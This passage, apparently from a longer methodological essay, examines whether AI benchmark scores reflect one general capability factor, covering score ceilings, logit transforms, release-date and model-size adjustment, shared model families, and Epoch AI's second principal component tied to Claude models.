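A benchmark that no longer separates the top five models can still separate them from models of three years ago. It therefore keeps most of its variance in a score matrix that spans many years, where the main problem is the bend in scores near the ceiling. When all the models come from the same few months, the bend is slight and the main problem is noise.

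### Remedies and what they cost

Rank correlations remove the effect of the bend because they compare only the order of the models, so in the five-model example the rank correlation is 1. But ranks discard the distances between models, which are needed to estimate the pace of progress. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) fitted a capability scale to 4,605 benchmark scores to estimate how fast AI prices fall at constant quality. Refitting the scale without six suspect benchmarks left the ranking almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.998. Yet in the estimates made without correcting for measurement error, the refit lowered the annual fall in the logarithm of price from 0.89 to 0.38.

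A logit transform, which replaces each score p with log(p / (1 − p)), keeps the distances. In the five-model example, it turns the two columns into θ + 2 and θ − 2, whose Pearson correlation is exactly 1. With real scores, the transform straightens the curve but magnifies the noise at its ends. On a 200-question test, going from 197 to 199 correct answers raises the logit by 1.1, as much as going from 100 to 150. Scores of 0% and 100% have no finite logit, so Zhu changes them to 0.1% and 99.9%. Straightening the curve raises correlations and noise lowers them, so the transform can raise or lower the first factor's share.

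Multiple-choice tests also need a correction for guessing. Subtracting the guessing rate changes a correlation when the scores are then logit-transformed, but not by itself, since it shifts every score on a test by the same amount. Kearns fixes the floor at one divided by the number of options, so for the 19 BBH tasks in that analysis, which have between 2 and 19 options, it ranges from 50% down to about 5%.

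A fixed floor makes the lowest scores very sensitive to luck. On a two-option task, the corrected logit is −3.2 for a score of 52% and −2.2 for 55%. With 250 questions, random error is about three points, so this one-unit difference may be due to chance. A model that only guesses will score below 50% about half the time, and the corrected logit of such a score is undefined. The analyst then has to drop the score or change it.

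Faulty questions can put the real ceiling below 100%. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, some automatic tests reject correct solutions. Akhtar and colleagues found documented quality problems, including wrong answers and leaked questions, for 40 of their 60 benchmarks. An analyst can allow for this by estimating the ceiling along with the rest of the curve, but the estimate has a large effect on the top models' logits. Going from 92% to 93% raises the logit by 0.14 if the ceiling is 100%, but by 0.70 if it is 94%.

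The data seldom determine the ceiling that precisely. Krakauer fitted growth curves to the record scores on five benchmarks, using 7 to 10 data points for each. The fitted ceiling was 94% for MMLU, 92% for GPQA Diamond and an impossible 104% for HumanEval. For GSM8K and MATH, a straight line with no ceiling fitted best.

Another remedy is to drop saturated benchmarks. To choose the benchmarks that link older and newer models, Zhu required at least ten scores from each side of July 2024 and a standard deviation of at least 10 percentage points among the newer models. Only ten of the 64 benchmarks qualified. The number that count as saturated depends on the cutoff. In the same data, leading models were within 2 points of the ceiling on one benchmark, within 5 points on three and within 10 points on six.

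The most thorough remedy is to fit a separate curve to each question. Bauer (2005) recommends nonlinear item response models for this, or polychoric correlations, which extend tetrachoric ones to answers with more than two categories. Hattie reports that guessing can distort tetrachoric correlations. This matters for multiple-choice questions but hardly for programming tasks, where a lucky guess is very unlikely.

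Question-level models avoid Kearns's assumption that all the questions in a benchmark are equally hard. Fitting them requires records of individual answers, but most developers publish only the total score, and Zhu found readable records for just five benchmarks. The ability estimated from those answers had a median rank correlation of 0.73 with the general capability scale, but the correlation for chess puzzles was only 0.10. Fitting individual questions therefore removes the distortion within a benchmark, but it does not make different benchmarks measure the same thing.

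### Comparing factors from different years

Benchmarks gradually stop separating new models, which complicates using a fixed set of them to track whether the general factor strengthens or weakens over time. Krakauer used MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval throughout. The first component's share of the variance was 92% among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven from April to September 2024 and 64% among four later ones.

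Krakauer suggests that the general factor split when reasoning models arrived, but ceilings and a narrower range of models would also lower its share of the variance. The last figure carries almost no information anyway, because the first component would average about 60% of the variance even if the scores of four models on four benchmarks were random. Krakauer acknowledges that four models cannot confirm a second factor.

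The alternative is to replace old benchmarks with harder ones, which Krakauer calls a "moving battery". Each year's benchmarks then separate that year's models, but the first component is a weighted sum of different tests each time. Even if it accounted for 80% of the variance in both a 2023 set and a 2026 set with no benchmarks in common, the two components could measure different things, such as general knowledge in 2023 and the ability to work for hours without losing track of the task in 2026.

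Linking the two sets requires benchmarks or models that appear in both, and the shared benchmarks are likely to be near the ceiling for the newer models or near the floor for the older ones. The second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard instead kept the same six benchmarks throughout. Its creators closed it in March 2025 because, according to Kearns, they considered those benchmarks obsolete for models that reason and act as agents.

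A metric without an upper limit still has these problems if its data come from tests that have one. For example, the original formula of the Epoch Capabilities Index would give no finite capability estimate for a model that scored 100% on every benchmark, because a higher estimate would always fit slightly better. Epoch AI requires at least two scores between 5% and 95% in a field to avoid noisy results in its index for that field.

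The time horizon, a metric from the evaluation organisation METR, is how long people take to complete the tasks that a model finishes with a given probability, usually 50%. It also has no upper limit, but measuring it requires tasks that the model often fails. If the longest available tasks take people 8 hours and a model completes 90% of them, the 50% point lies beyond the data. The time horizon is then about 100 hours if each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by 0.6, but about 54 hours if it lowers them by 0.8. Weak models have the opposite problem, because they fail nearly everything and their horizons depend on a few very short tasks.

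The relationship also becomes curved again when an unbounded metric is compared with a percentage. In the five-model example, ability has a correlation of only 0.95 with each benchmark, even though ability alone determines the scores.

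## How much of the general factor is release date and model size?

Two unrelated skills will correlate across AI models if both improve every year. Suppose developers get steadily better at teaching models to translate and, through separate work, to play chess. Across several years of models, the two scores will rise together, even if each year's best model at chess translates no better than other models released that year. If each test correlates at 0.8 with release date, and the two have nothing else in common, they will correlate with each other at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

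Real benchmarks correlate with release date about this strongly. Release date accounts for 47% to 72% of the variance in the five benchmarks that Krakauer analysed, which corresponds to correlations of 0.69 to 0.85. The capability scale in Zhu's study of AI prices has a rank correlation of 0.88 with release date across 757 models. Two metrics that each had a correlation of 0.88 with release date would correlate with each other at about 0.77 for that reason alone.

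### Holding the date fixed

A partial correlation estimates how well two benchmarks agree among models of the same age. Standardise the scores and the release dates, and let r₁ₜ be the correlation between the first benchmark and the date t. The best straight-line prediction of a model's score from its date is then r₁ₜ × t. Subtract that prediction from every score, and do the same for the second benchmark. The date-adjusted scores have variances of 1 − r₁ₜ² and 1 − r₂ₜ², and the average of their products is r₁₂ − r₁ₜr₂ₜ. Dividing that average by the two standard deviations gives the partial correlation:

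r₁₂.ₜ = (r₁₂ − r₁ₜr₂ₜ) / √[(1 − r₁ₜ²)(1 − r₂ₜ²)]

Suppose two benchmarks correlate at 0.73 with each other, and each correlates at 0.8 with release date. With release date held fixed, their correlation is (0.73 − 0.64) / (1 − 0.64) = 0.25. Among models of the same age, scores on one benchmark would then explain only about 6% of the variation in scores on the other.

The partial correlation is sensitive to the correlation with date. It would be 0.47 if the correlation with date were 0.7 instead of 0.8, and 0.03 if that correlation were 0.85. An analyst with a few dozen models can't estimate the correlation with date precisely enough to tell these cases apart.

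The same subtraction works on a whole correlation table. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, describes date adjustment as removing a single component from the table. If b lists each benchmark's correlation with date, what remains is

R − bbᵀ

which the analyst then rescales so that the diagonal is 1 again. If the general factor were nothing but a shared time trend, its loadings would be proportional to b and the subtraction would remove it completely. If it had no relation to date, the subtraction would leave it alone.

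A shared trend over time can make two fairly distinct skills look much more alike. In the earlier example, two coding and two knowledge benchmarks correlate at 0.8 within each pair and 0.6 across the pairs. If all four also correlate at 0.7 with release date, adjusting for date lowers the correlations to 0.61 within the pairs and 0.22 across them. The first component's share of the variance falls from 75% to 51%, while the share of the contrast between coding and knowledge rises from 15% to 29%. The contrast's eigenvalue is now 1.18, so the Kaiser rule would keep two components instead of one.

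In real data, the first dimension shrinks after adjusting for release date but still explains most of the variance. Its share of the total variance fell from 90% to 77% in Krakauer's analysis, and its share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6% in Zhu's. Both analyses removed a straight-line trend. If scores on every benchmark jumped when reasoning models arrived, a straight line would capture only part of the jump, and the rest would still make the date-adjusted scores correlate.

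### Do benchmarks in the same field agree more?

Epoch AI sorted the benchmarks in its database into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, and computed the rank correlation for each pair. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, with 0.73 overall. (Epoch AI gives the number of benchmarks as 17 in the summary of the study and 15 in the analysis. Epoch AI's newsletter version has 15.)

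A shared time trend compresses the gap between the median correlation for benchmarks in different fields (0.68) and the median for benchmarks in the same field (0.79). If every benchmark's scores correlated at 0.8 with model release date, holding the date fixed would lower these medians to 0.11 and 0.42, and a benchmark's field would matter noticeably more. This is only an illustration, since the true correlations with date surely differ between benchmarks. Epoch AI cites the high agreement between benchmarks as a reason for having a single capability index, but the raw medians are also compatible with quite distinct skills.

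Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering a wide range of release dates tend to correlate more strongly with one another. Its data for METR's time horizon run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would put those models in the same order. Fiction.liveBench, a test of understanding long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, which are close enough in ability for two benchmarks to rank them differently. A high correlation for the time horizon and a lower one for Fiction.liveBench may therefore reflect the choice of models more than what the benchmarks measure.

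Some of the correlations are also very uncertain, because Epoch AI required only five models in common for each pair of benchmarks. With five models, the usual 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.73 runs from about −0.4 to 0.98. The medians are more reliable, but many pairs share the same few models, so their errors don't cancel as independent errors would.

### Removing model size

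The models on the Open LLM Leaderboard range from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters, so size is an obvious possible reason for their scores to correlate. Kearns tested this with 4,395 of the models and 19 subtasks of BBH (BIG-Bench Hard), which include detecting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. Rank correlations between pairs of subtasks averaged 0.64 and ranged from 0.11 to 0.93.

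Kearns fitted an S-shaped curve to predict each subtask's scores from the logarithm of the number of parameters. Size explained between 12% and 52% of the variance, depending on the subtask. Subtracting the predictions lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48 and the first eigenvalue from 11.70 to 9.34, out of a possible 19. The partial-correlation formula gives about the same average correlation if size explains 31% of the variance in a typical subtask: (0.64 − 0.31) / (1 − 0.31) = 0.48. Size accounts for a good part of the agreement, but models of equal size still differ in ways that affect most subtasks.

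Kearns nevertheless concludes that the general factor is "best explained as a proxy for model scale". The argument for this compares ordinary factor analysis with a new statistical model, the structured capabilities model, which has two equations:

capabilities = w × log(size) + remainder

scores = loadings × capabilities + unique part

The first equation comes from scaling laws and the second from factor analysis. Size doesn't replace the capabilities here. It helps to predict them, and w holds one weight for each of five factors. Kearns also applied the logit transform with a correction for guessing, so that capability could have an S-shaped relation to the original percentages. Fitting the model with and without each of these two changes gives four versions:

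| Scores | Size included? | Largest factors' shares of common variance | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | No | 72%, 16% | 0.088 |
| Raw | Yes | not given | 0.089 |
| Logit | No | 41%, 37%, 14% | 0.062 |
| Logit | Yes | 41%, 36%, 14% | 0.068 |

In the first version, a dominant factor accounts for 72% of the common variance, and size explains 47% of the variation in models' scores on that factor. The logit transform split the factor, which is already gone in the third version, where the data contain no information about size. Adding size in the last version changed almost nothing, yet Kearns takes the factor's absence there as evidence that it was an illusion produced by size.

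The split doesn't rule out a general factor either. Kearns's statistical model lets its factors correlate, so the three large ones could share a general factor, as the correlated coding and knowledge factors did earlier. Model size also explains between 38% and 55% of the variance in each of the three. If correlating with size made the original factor just a proxy for scale, the factors that Kearns presents as valid capabilities would be proxies too.

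Adding size improved the Akaike information criterion by about 3,300 points for the logit scores, although RMSEA got slightly worse. This large improvement shows only that size helps to predict the scores. In a sample of 4,395, any variable that explained half the variance in one precisely measured factor would improve the criterion by about 3,000 points, whether it caused the ability or was only correlated with it.

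Kearns then compared the structured capabilities model with observational scaling laws, which use principal components and have no separate term for size. Each method estimated five capabilities from 18 subtasks, used the lowest 80% of scores on the 19th subtask to learn how the capabilities related to it, and predicted the highest 20%. The average squared error on the logit scale was 1.156 for the structured capabilities model and 1.473 for observational scaling laws.

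This difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). Kearns's test seems to treat the two sets of errors as independent samples, although both methods predicted the same 19 subtasks. Pairing the errors by subtask lowers the p-value to about 0.18, which is still not significant. A single subtask, temporal sequences, accounts for 70% of the net difference. Even a significant difference would not have isolated the effect of size, because the two methods also differ in how they treat measurement error and whether they transform the scores first.

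The third method, which predicted the held-out scores from model size alone, had an average error of 3.561, more than twice that of either of the other two. Scores on the other subtasks therefore contain much information about a model's ability that its parameter count does not. Some of that information may still reflect scale in a broader sense, since developers can train models of the same size on very different amounts of text. A fuller test would also control for training data.

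### Size as a cause of ability

Controlling for a variable makes most sense when it affects the scores without affecting the ability of interest. If some benchmark runs allowed twice as many attempts per question, an analyst would want to remove the effect of the extra attempts. Model size is different, because developers make models larger to make them more capable. Similarly, schooling improves people's reading, so two reading tests will correlate less among people with equal schooling than in the whole population, but that doesn't make reading ability a proxy for schooling.

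A simplified example shows what adjustment can reveal. In each of the cases below, two tests correlate at 0.81.

| How the scores arise | Correlation with size held fixed |
|---|---|
| One ability, with half its variance due to size | 0.68 |
| One ability, with all its variance due to size | 0 |
| Two separate skills, each correlating at 0.9 with size | 0 |

In the first two cases, both tests have a loading of 0.9 on the same ability. The correlation still falls when size is held fixed, so a fall is not evidence against a general ability. The last two cases look identical before and after the adjustment, although one involves a single ability and the other two, so no analysis of those scores and sizes alone could tell them apart. The 0.48 that remains in Kearns's data at least shows that the subtasks share something besides parameter count.

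Training experiments are better evidence about causes than correlations across unrelated models. Within model families that share a training recipe, Ruan and colleagues' first component closely followed compute, so the larger models probably scored better because of the added compute. Kearns cautions that the structured capabilities model is purely observational, so it can't support causal claims.

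Still, size alone doesn't determine capability. Ho and colleagues use their capability scale to estimate how much more efficient training algorithms have become, which would make no sense if compute alone determined what a model could do. A general factor that correlates with both size and efficiency could measure the capability they produce together.

Controlling for size is reasonable when the question is how models differ apart from size. *AI Cartography* (2026), for instance, includes the logarithm of size in its analysis of why leaderboard scores vary, because differences between groups of models might otherwise reflect only their sizes.

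Release date is a proxy for everything that tends to come with newer models, including more compute, better data and better training methods. Zhu therefore writes that date adjustment "does not treat time as noise" and that the component it removes contains real progress. The adjusted scores show whether a model is good for its age, not whether models are getting better. If every benchmark measured the same ability perfectly and that ability rose on an exact schedule, date adjustment would leave no differences between models to analyse.

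The fall in the first factor's share doesn't measure what fraction of the factor reflects only release date, because adjustment changes both the numerator and the denominator of the share. In a subsample of 58 models with known training compute, Zhu found that removing date lowered the share by 16.5 points, but removing date and compute together lowered it by only 9.3 points. Zhu suggests that the two predictors split their common variance, since later models also tend to be larger. Overlap alone can't explain the smaller drop, because removing both takes at least as much variance out of every benchmark as removing date does. Either removing compute as well shrank the other factors proportionally more than the first, or the estimates from 58 models are too noisy to compare.

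### Comparing models released at about the same time

An analyst can also compare only models released within a few months of each other. Unlike subtracting a linear trend, this doesn't assume that progress follows a straight line, and it reflects the choice a buyer faces among current models. Over a long time range, two measures can correlate just because both rise with time. Height and vocabulary correlate strongly across children aged 4 to 14 but hardly at all among ten-year-olds, while two good vocabulary tests would still agree among ten-year-olds. If two AI benchmarks agree within a release window, shared improvement over time cannot be the main reason.

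Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, made a rough version of this comparison. They tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that benchmarks of different capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, often ranked the models as similarly as benchmarks of the same capability did. The findings held when they separately analyzed the 27 models released before October 2024 and the 26 released after.

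This is evidence that the high correlations between fields don't come only from pooling old and new models. But each group covers about a year or more. The earlier one includes Llama 2, from July 2023, and the later one runs at least to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. The open models also range from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters. A shorter window would reduce the effect of date but not of size, since developers often release small and large versions of a model on the same day. Separating the effects of date and size would require many models of similar age and similar size, and developers of the strongest models rarely publish their sizes.

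Low agreement within a window is harder to interpret than high agreement. According to *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026), Perlitz and colleagues showed in 2025 that measured agreement between benchmarks depends on which models one compares, how many, and whether one looks at the whole ranking or only the top. Range restriction also lowers correlations among models from the same few months. With 20 models, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.5 runs from 0.07 to 0.77.

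One remedy is to measure each benchmark's reliability, which is its correlation with an equally long version made of new questions of the same kind. If two benchmarks correlate at 0.5 within a window and each has a reliability of 0.6, Spearman's formula gives 0.5 / √(0.6 × 0.6) = 0.83 for the correlation between what they measure, so most of the apparent disagreement would be noise. If each reliability were 0.95, the corrected correlation would be 0.53, and the benchmarks would probably be measuring partly different skills.

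Two metrics can correlate perfectly within every window and still show different rates of progress, because a correlation ignores averages. Suppose two benchmarks always rank the current models identically, but the average score rises by 10 points a year on one and 2 points a year on the other. Either would work equally well for choosing a model this month, but they would give very different estimates of how fast AI is improving. Seeing that difference requires comparing models from different years.

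## How do shared developers and training methods shape the factors?

Comparing models released at the same time removes the shared trend of improvement, but many of those models also share an ancestor. A developer may release a base model with a chat version and several smaller versions. Others then fine-tune these models (continue training them on a small extra dataset), merge related models by averaging their parameters, or store the parameters less precisely to save memory. Each model gets its own row in the score matrix, though its strengths and weaknesses are usually close to its parent's. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues call this pseudo-replication. It makes estimates look more precise than they are and shifts the factors toward whatever distinguishes the families with the most models.

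### Fewer independent models than rows

The data in *AI Cartography* are 4,287 submissions to the Open LLM Leaderboard from 54 model families, an average of about 79 per family. How much independent evidence they contain depends on how alike the relatives are. If two benchmarks are truly unrelated and all families are the same size, the effective number of models for estimating their correlation is

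N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ₁ρ₂]

where m is the number of models per family, and ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the correlations between relatives' scores on the first and second benchmark. If both are 0.5, the 4,287 models provide as much evidence as about 210 unrelated ones. The 95% margin of error grows from ±0.03 to ±0.14. Real families differ greatly in size, which lowers the effective number further.

A large family can also create a factor. Suppose two skills are unrelated among most models, but one family makes up 20 of the 100 models and scores two standard deviations above the rest on both. The two benchmarks will then correlate at 0.39. If the family scored two standard deviations above the rest on one benchmark and two below on the other, the correlation would be −0.39, and an analyst might conclude that improving one skill weakens the other. In both cases the factor only separates the family from the other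 models. Burnell and colleagues' reasoning factor, on which two versions of InstructGPT scored far above the other 27 models, may be a small example.

The usual checks don't detect this. Parallel analysis shuffles each benchmark's scores among the models, which removes the similarity within model families along with every other correlation, so a family factor easily exceeds the corresponding factor from the shuffled data. Holding out random models doesn't help much either, because most of them have close relatives in the remaining data.

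### Counting families instead of models

The simplest remedy is to keep one row per base model. In the example above, this would replace the family's 20 rows with one and lower the correlation from 0.39 to about 0.05. But it discards real differences, since a model with reasoning training can be far better at mathematics than its base model. It also requires knowing which models are related, which developers often don't disclose.

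Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, use a method from population genetics to infer how closely models are related from the text they write. The method treats each prompt as a gene and the first four characters of a model's continuation as its variant of that gene. Each model continues each of 128 short prompts 32 times. The similarity between two models is 1 if they produce the same variants equally often and 0 if they have none in common. The resulting family trees matched most of the known relationships among 111 open and 45 closed models.

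Relatedness has no single correct measure, however. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) introduces one based on ordinary chat replies. In a comparison on 30 models, this measure ranked pairs of models differently than PhyloLM did.

Yax and colleagues also used their similarities to predict benchmark scores. Because scores can be highly correlated within a family, they fitted the prediction to all families but one and tested it on the remaining one. This is a much harder test than leaving out single models, and it would also be a good way to test the factor-based predictions described earlier.

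Linguists have a similar problem, because related languages inherit features from a common ancestor. *Computational Typology* (2025) describes a hierarchical model that splits each language's value for a feature into a part shared by its family and a part of its own, then estimates the correlation between features for each part. In one application, two grammatical features correlated across families, but the data could not show whether they also correlated within families.

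The same split would be informative for benchmarks. If half the variance in each of two benchmarks lies between model families, their overall correlation is the average of the correlation between families and the correlation within them. Suppose developers who concentrate on coding neglect images, so coding and image scores correlate at −0.4 between families. Within each family, larger models are better at both, so the correlation is 0.8. The overall correlation is then 0.2, which doesn't measure the developers' priorities or the effect of making a model larger.

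Another remedy is to resample whole families. The analyst draws families at random with replacement, keeps every model in each, recomputes the factors, and repeats the process many times. Any one family will be missing from roughly a third of the draws, and a factor that disappears whenever that family is missing is probably specific to it. *Phylogenetic typology* (2021) applies the same principle to languages by treating entire lineages as the data points in cross-validation. With only five or six major developers of closed models, though, the draws would vary so much that the analyst could learn little from them.

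### Six structures for one leaderboard

*AI Cartography* tests how the leaderboard's six benchmarks are related, using nearly 88 million answers to individual questions. Fitting all the questions at once would take too much computing, so Hardy and colleagues drew a small random set of questions from each benchmark 400 times and fitted six candidate structures to each draw.

| Structure | RMSEA | CFI | AUC |
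|---|---|---|---|
| Six unrelated benchmark factors | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.95 |
| One general factor | 0.06 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| General factor acting through benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Six correlated benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Bifactor | 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Bifactor with correlated benchmark factors | 0.04 | 0.89 | 0.77 |

The last column shows how good the predictions were for answers that the analysts held out. It is the probability that a correct answer gets a higher prediction than an incorrect one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

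The most flexible structure, in the last row, reproduces the correlations best but predicts held-out answers poorly, which suggests overfitting. Hardy and colleagues therefore prefer the ordinary bifactor structure, in which each question depends on a general factor and on one factor for its benchmark. The six unrelated factors have a poor CFI, which rules out the idea that the benchmarks have nothing in common. But the unrelated factors predict held-out answers just as well, so those predictions aren't evidence for a general factor.

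None of the six structures reaches the conventional CFI of 0.95, although five have an acceptable RMSEA. In the earlier coding and knowledge example, high loadings made a small misfit look severe. Single questions have the opposite effect, because they correlate weakly and leave little misfit for RMSEA to detect. All six structures underestimate how strongly questions from different benchmarks are related. One possible reason is that a habit such as keeping to the requested answer format helps on several benchmarks, even though it isn't the skill that any of them tests.

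Hardy and colleagues also shuffled the questions among the benchmarks and refitted the structures. The bifactor structure's CFI fell from 0.84 to 0.80, still above the single general factor's 0.76. So a little under half of the bifactor structure's advantage comes from having more loadings to adjust, and the rest from the real grouping of questions into benchmarks. Bifactor models are also known to exaggerate general factors in data on people, and nobody has established whether the same is true for AI models.

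### How much depends on the contributor and on size?

A second analysis in *AI Cartography* divides the variance in benchmark scores among its sources. Differences in difficulty between benchmarks account for 43%, contributors for 8.6%, architecture for 4.2%, and deployment type, which includes the kind of post-training, for 1.9%. The rest comes from combinations of these and from unexplained variation.

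A contributor is essentially a Hugging Face account, and the 8.6% covers anything an account's models have in common, such as training data, computing budget or tuning recipe. Contributors accounted for more variance than architecture in every version of the analysis, but the estimates are imprecise, with 90% intervals of 4% to 13% for contributors and 2% to 9% for architecture.

The total used to calculate the 8.6% includes differences between easy and hard benchmarks, which don't affect how models rank. Without those differences, the contributors' share would be about 15%. In a third analysis, which uses the latent abilities instead of the scores and controls for model size and deployment type, the contributors' share is 3.0%. Much of the difference between contributors may therefore come from the size and type of model that each submits.

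Hardy and colleagues link about 40% of the variance to model size. This figure combines the average gain from a larger model, the differences in that gain between benchmarks, contributors and so on, and a term that depends on the average logarithm of model size. A calculation from the published figures suggests that the last term accounts for about 22 of the 40 percentage points, and counting parameters in millions instead of billions would change it. On a narrower measure, the average trend with size accounts for only 13.5% of the variance, or 26% excluding benchmark difficulty.

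They also ask whether the gain from size is dependable. Their reliability index is

β² / (β² + τ²)

where β is the average gain from a tenfold increase in parameters, and τ² is the variance of that gain. For raw scores the reliability is 0.53, which means that the gain's standard deviation is 94% of its average. If the gains followed a normal distribution, about one in seven would be zero or negative. Differences between benchmarks account for 30% of this instability and differences between contributors for 17%.

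For the general factor, the reliability is 0.97, far higher than for raw scores, but Hardy and colleagues warn in a footnote that the two figures are "not directly exchangeable". For raw scores, τ² measures how much the gain from a larger model varies across benchmarks, contributors, architectures and deployment types. For the general factor, they calculate τ² from the variation between random draws of questions. The 0.97 therefore mainly shows that other questions from the same six benchmarks would give nearly the same slope, not that every contributor gets the same benefit from a larger model.

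A general factor also averages out differences between benchmarks, so the comparison may be fairer if we leave out every source of instability that involves the benchmark. Doing so raises the figure for raw scores from 0.53 to about 0.70, though the two figures being compared still measure different kinds of variation.

The benchmark factors also depend on training methods. A chat template separates a user's turn from the model's, and its use usually indicates instruction training. Models tested with a template scored 1.82 units higher on the factor for IFEval and 1.03 units lower on the factor for MuSR. Hardy and colleagues suggest that training models to follow instructions may weaken the flexible reasoning that MuSR requires. The MuSR estimate is much less stable than the IFEval estimate, with a reliability of 0.47 compared with 0.99. Contributors supplied the labels and may have got them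 wrong, and models with and without a template probably differ in other ways.

The adjustments change the rankings most near the top of the leaderboard. Rankings by the adjusted general factor correlated at 0.86 with the leaderboard's own, and about 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one of the roughly 43 models in the top 1% did.

### Epoch AI's second component

A handful of developers produce nearly all the strongest closed models, while open models have thousands of contributors. This makes it harder to tell whether a factor in closed models' scores reflects a skill or a developer's habits. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by Greg Burnham, shows this difficulty with a principal component analysis of the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index.

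Burnham kept benchmarks created in 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores. Where a model had results at several reasoning settings, Burnham used the best result. Burnham then converted the scores to logits and filled each missing score with an average from the five most similar models, giving closer models more weight.

The first component accounts for about half the variance. All its weights are positive, and the 12 largest range from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems. The second component has weights of both signs, and these are the largest:

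| Benchmark | Type of task | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated company | +0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a desktop computer | +0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a desktop computer | +0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | +0.33 |
| VideoMME | Answering questions about videos | −0.35 |
| VPCT | Predicting simple physics from pictures | −0.28 |
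| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |

Burnham initially interpreted this component as being good at agentic tasks but bad at vision and perhaps mathematics. A colleague said, "it's Claude." The five highest-scoring models on it are all Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4. The five lowest-scoring are all from OpenAI: GPT-5, o4-mini, GPT-4o-mini and two versions of GPT-4o. The component's sign is arbitrary, so one could equally reverse it and name the component after OpenAI.

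The component is barely distinguishable from noise. In a parallel analysis, it was slightly larger than the corresponding component from random data, and Epoch AI calls it borderline significant. The models at its two ends are also far from independent. For example, two of the five Claude models are the June and October 2024 versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Filling in missing scores from similar models could also make models in the same family look more alike than they are. If a Claude model's nearest neighbours are other Claude models, each of its missing scores becomes an average of theirs. A fair parallel analysis would need random data with the same gaps, filled in the same way.

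Even if the component is real, it may not measure agentic skill in general. Burnham connects it to Anthropic's focus on agentic coding, yet SWE-bench Verified is not among the benchmarks with the largest weights. And in Zeng and Papailiopoulos's larger matrix, agentic web search was on the same side of the second factor as competition mathematics, not on the opposite side. A useful check would be to remove the Claude models and repeat the analysis. If the same benchmarks still formed a contrast among the other developers' models, the component would reflect a difference between skills that Anthropic happens to favour. (The component compares models with one another, so it doesn't show how fast agentic scores are growing.)

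### One ability, or many skills that improve together?

Burnham uses the second component to ask why the first one exists, and describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single ability determines how well a model performs on seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can only raise or lower that ability. In the "contingent" world, each skill requires separate work, but scores still rise together because customers want models that can do everything and developers work on all the skills at once. Epoch AI notes that benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds.

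The history of AI has examples of each. AlphaGo played Go better than any person but could do nothing else. Early language models, trained mainly to predict the next word, overtook specialised systems on many language tasks. Burnham takes the Claude component as a little evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's models excelled at agentic work without being exceptional at advanced mathematics. Burnham sees stronger evidence in how much developers spend on specialised training data for particular industries. But that spending isn't conclusive, because training for one industry might also improve performance in others.

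Psychologists have argued about the same question for over a century. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* distinguishes a reflective factor, which causes the test scores, from a formative one, which results from them. The deep view treats the general factor as a cause, while the contingent view treats it as only a summary, like an average of a country's prices.

Thomson's sampling theory shows how benchmark scores can fit a single general factor even when no single ability causes them. If there are 1,000 small, independent skills and each benchmark draws on a random 600 of them, two benchmarks will share about 360 skills, so they will correlate at about 360/600, or 0.6. More generally, benchmarks that draw on proportions p₁ and p₂ of the skills have an expected correlation of √(p₁p₂). A single factor with loadings of √p₁ and √p₂ implies the same correlation, so even perfectly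 measured correlations could not show which account is right. For AI models, the small skills might be facts, phrases and procedures that a model picks up from its training text.

*Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* reviews objections to both accounts. A century of research on the general factor in people has produced no consensus on what it is. Sampling theory has trouble explaining why some very narrow tests load highly on the general factor, since a narrow test should draw on few of the small skills. It also has trouble explaining why some clearly related tests, such as repeating a list of digits forwards and repeating it backwards, correlate only modestly.

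Mutualism, which Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006, offers a third explanation. Abilities start out separate but help one another to grow, as when a larger vocabulary makes it easier to learn to reason. In the simplest case with two abilities, each ends up at

x₁ = K₁ + Mx₂ and x₂ = K₂ + Mx₁

where K₁ and K₂ are the levels that the abilities would reach alone, and M is the strength of the help. If K₁ and K₂ are unrelated and equally variable, the abilities correlate at 2M / (1 + M²). With M at 0.5, that is 0.8, although no common ability exists.

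There is some evidence for mutualism in people. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* tested 566 people aged 14 to 25 twice, about a year and a half apart. Those who started with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those who started out reasoning better gained more in vocabulary. A mutualism model described these changes better than a model with a single general ability did. But the study covered only two abilities.

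Mutualism falls between Burnham's two worlds because it treats skills as separate but holds that work on one also improves others. The explanations therefore differ in what should happen when a developer trains one skill. In the contingent world, only that skill improves. Sampling theory predicts gains on benchmarks that draw on the same small skills, and mutualism predicts gains that spread gradually to the skills that the trained one helps. In the deep world, a model can improve at one task only by improving at all of them. Another table of correlations among finished models would be weak evidence because it wouldn't isolate the effect of training a single skill.

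Burnham proposes testing models on something unusual that they could not have been trained on, and checking whether the scores follow the general dimension. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what was in the training data. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, which could make the general dimension look weaker than it is.

### Giving every model the same preparation

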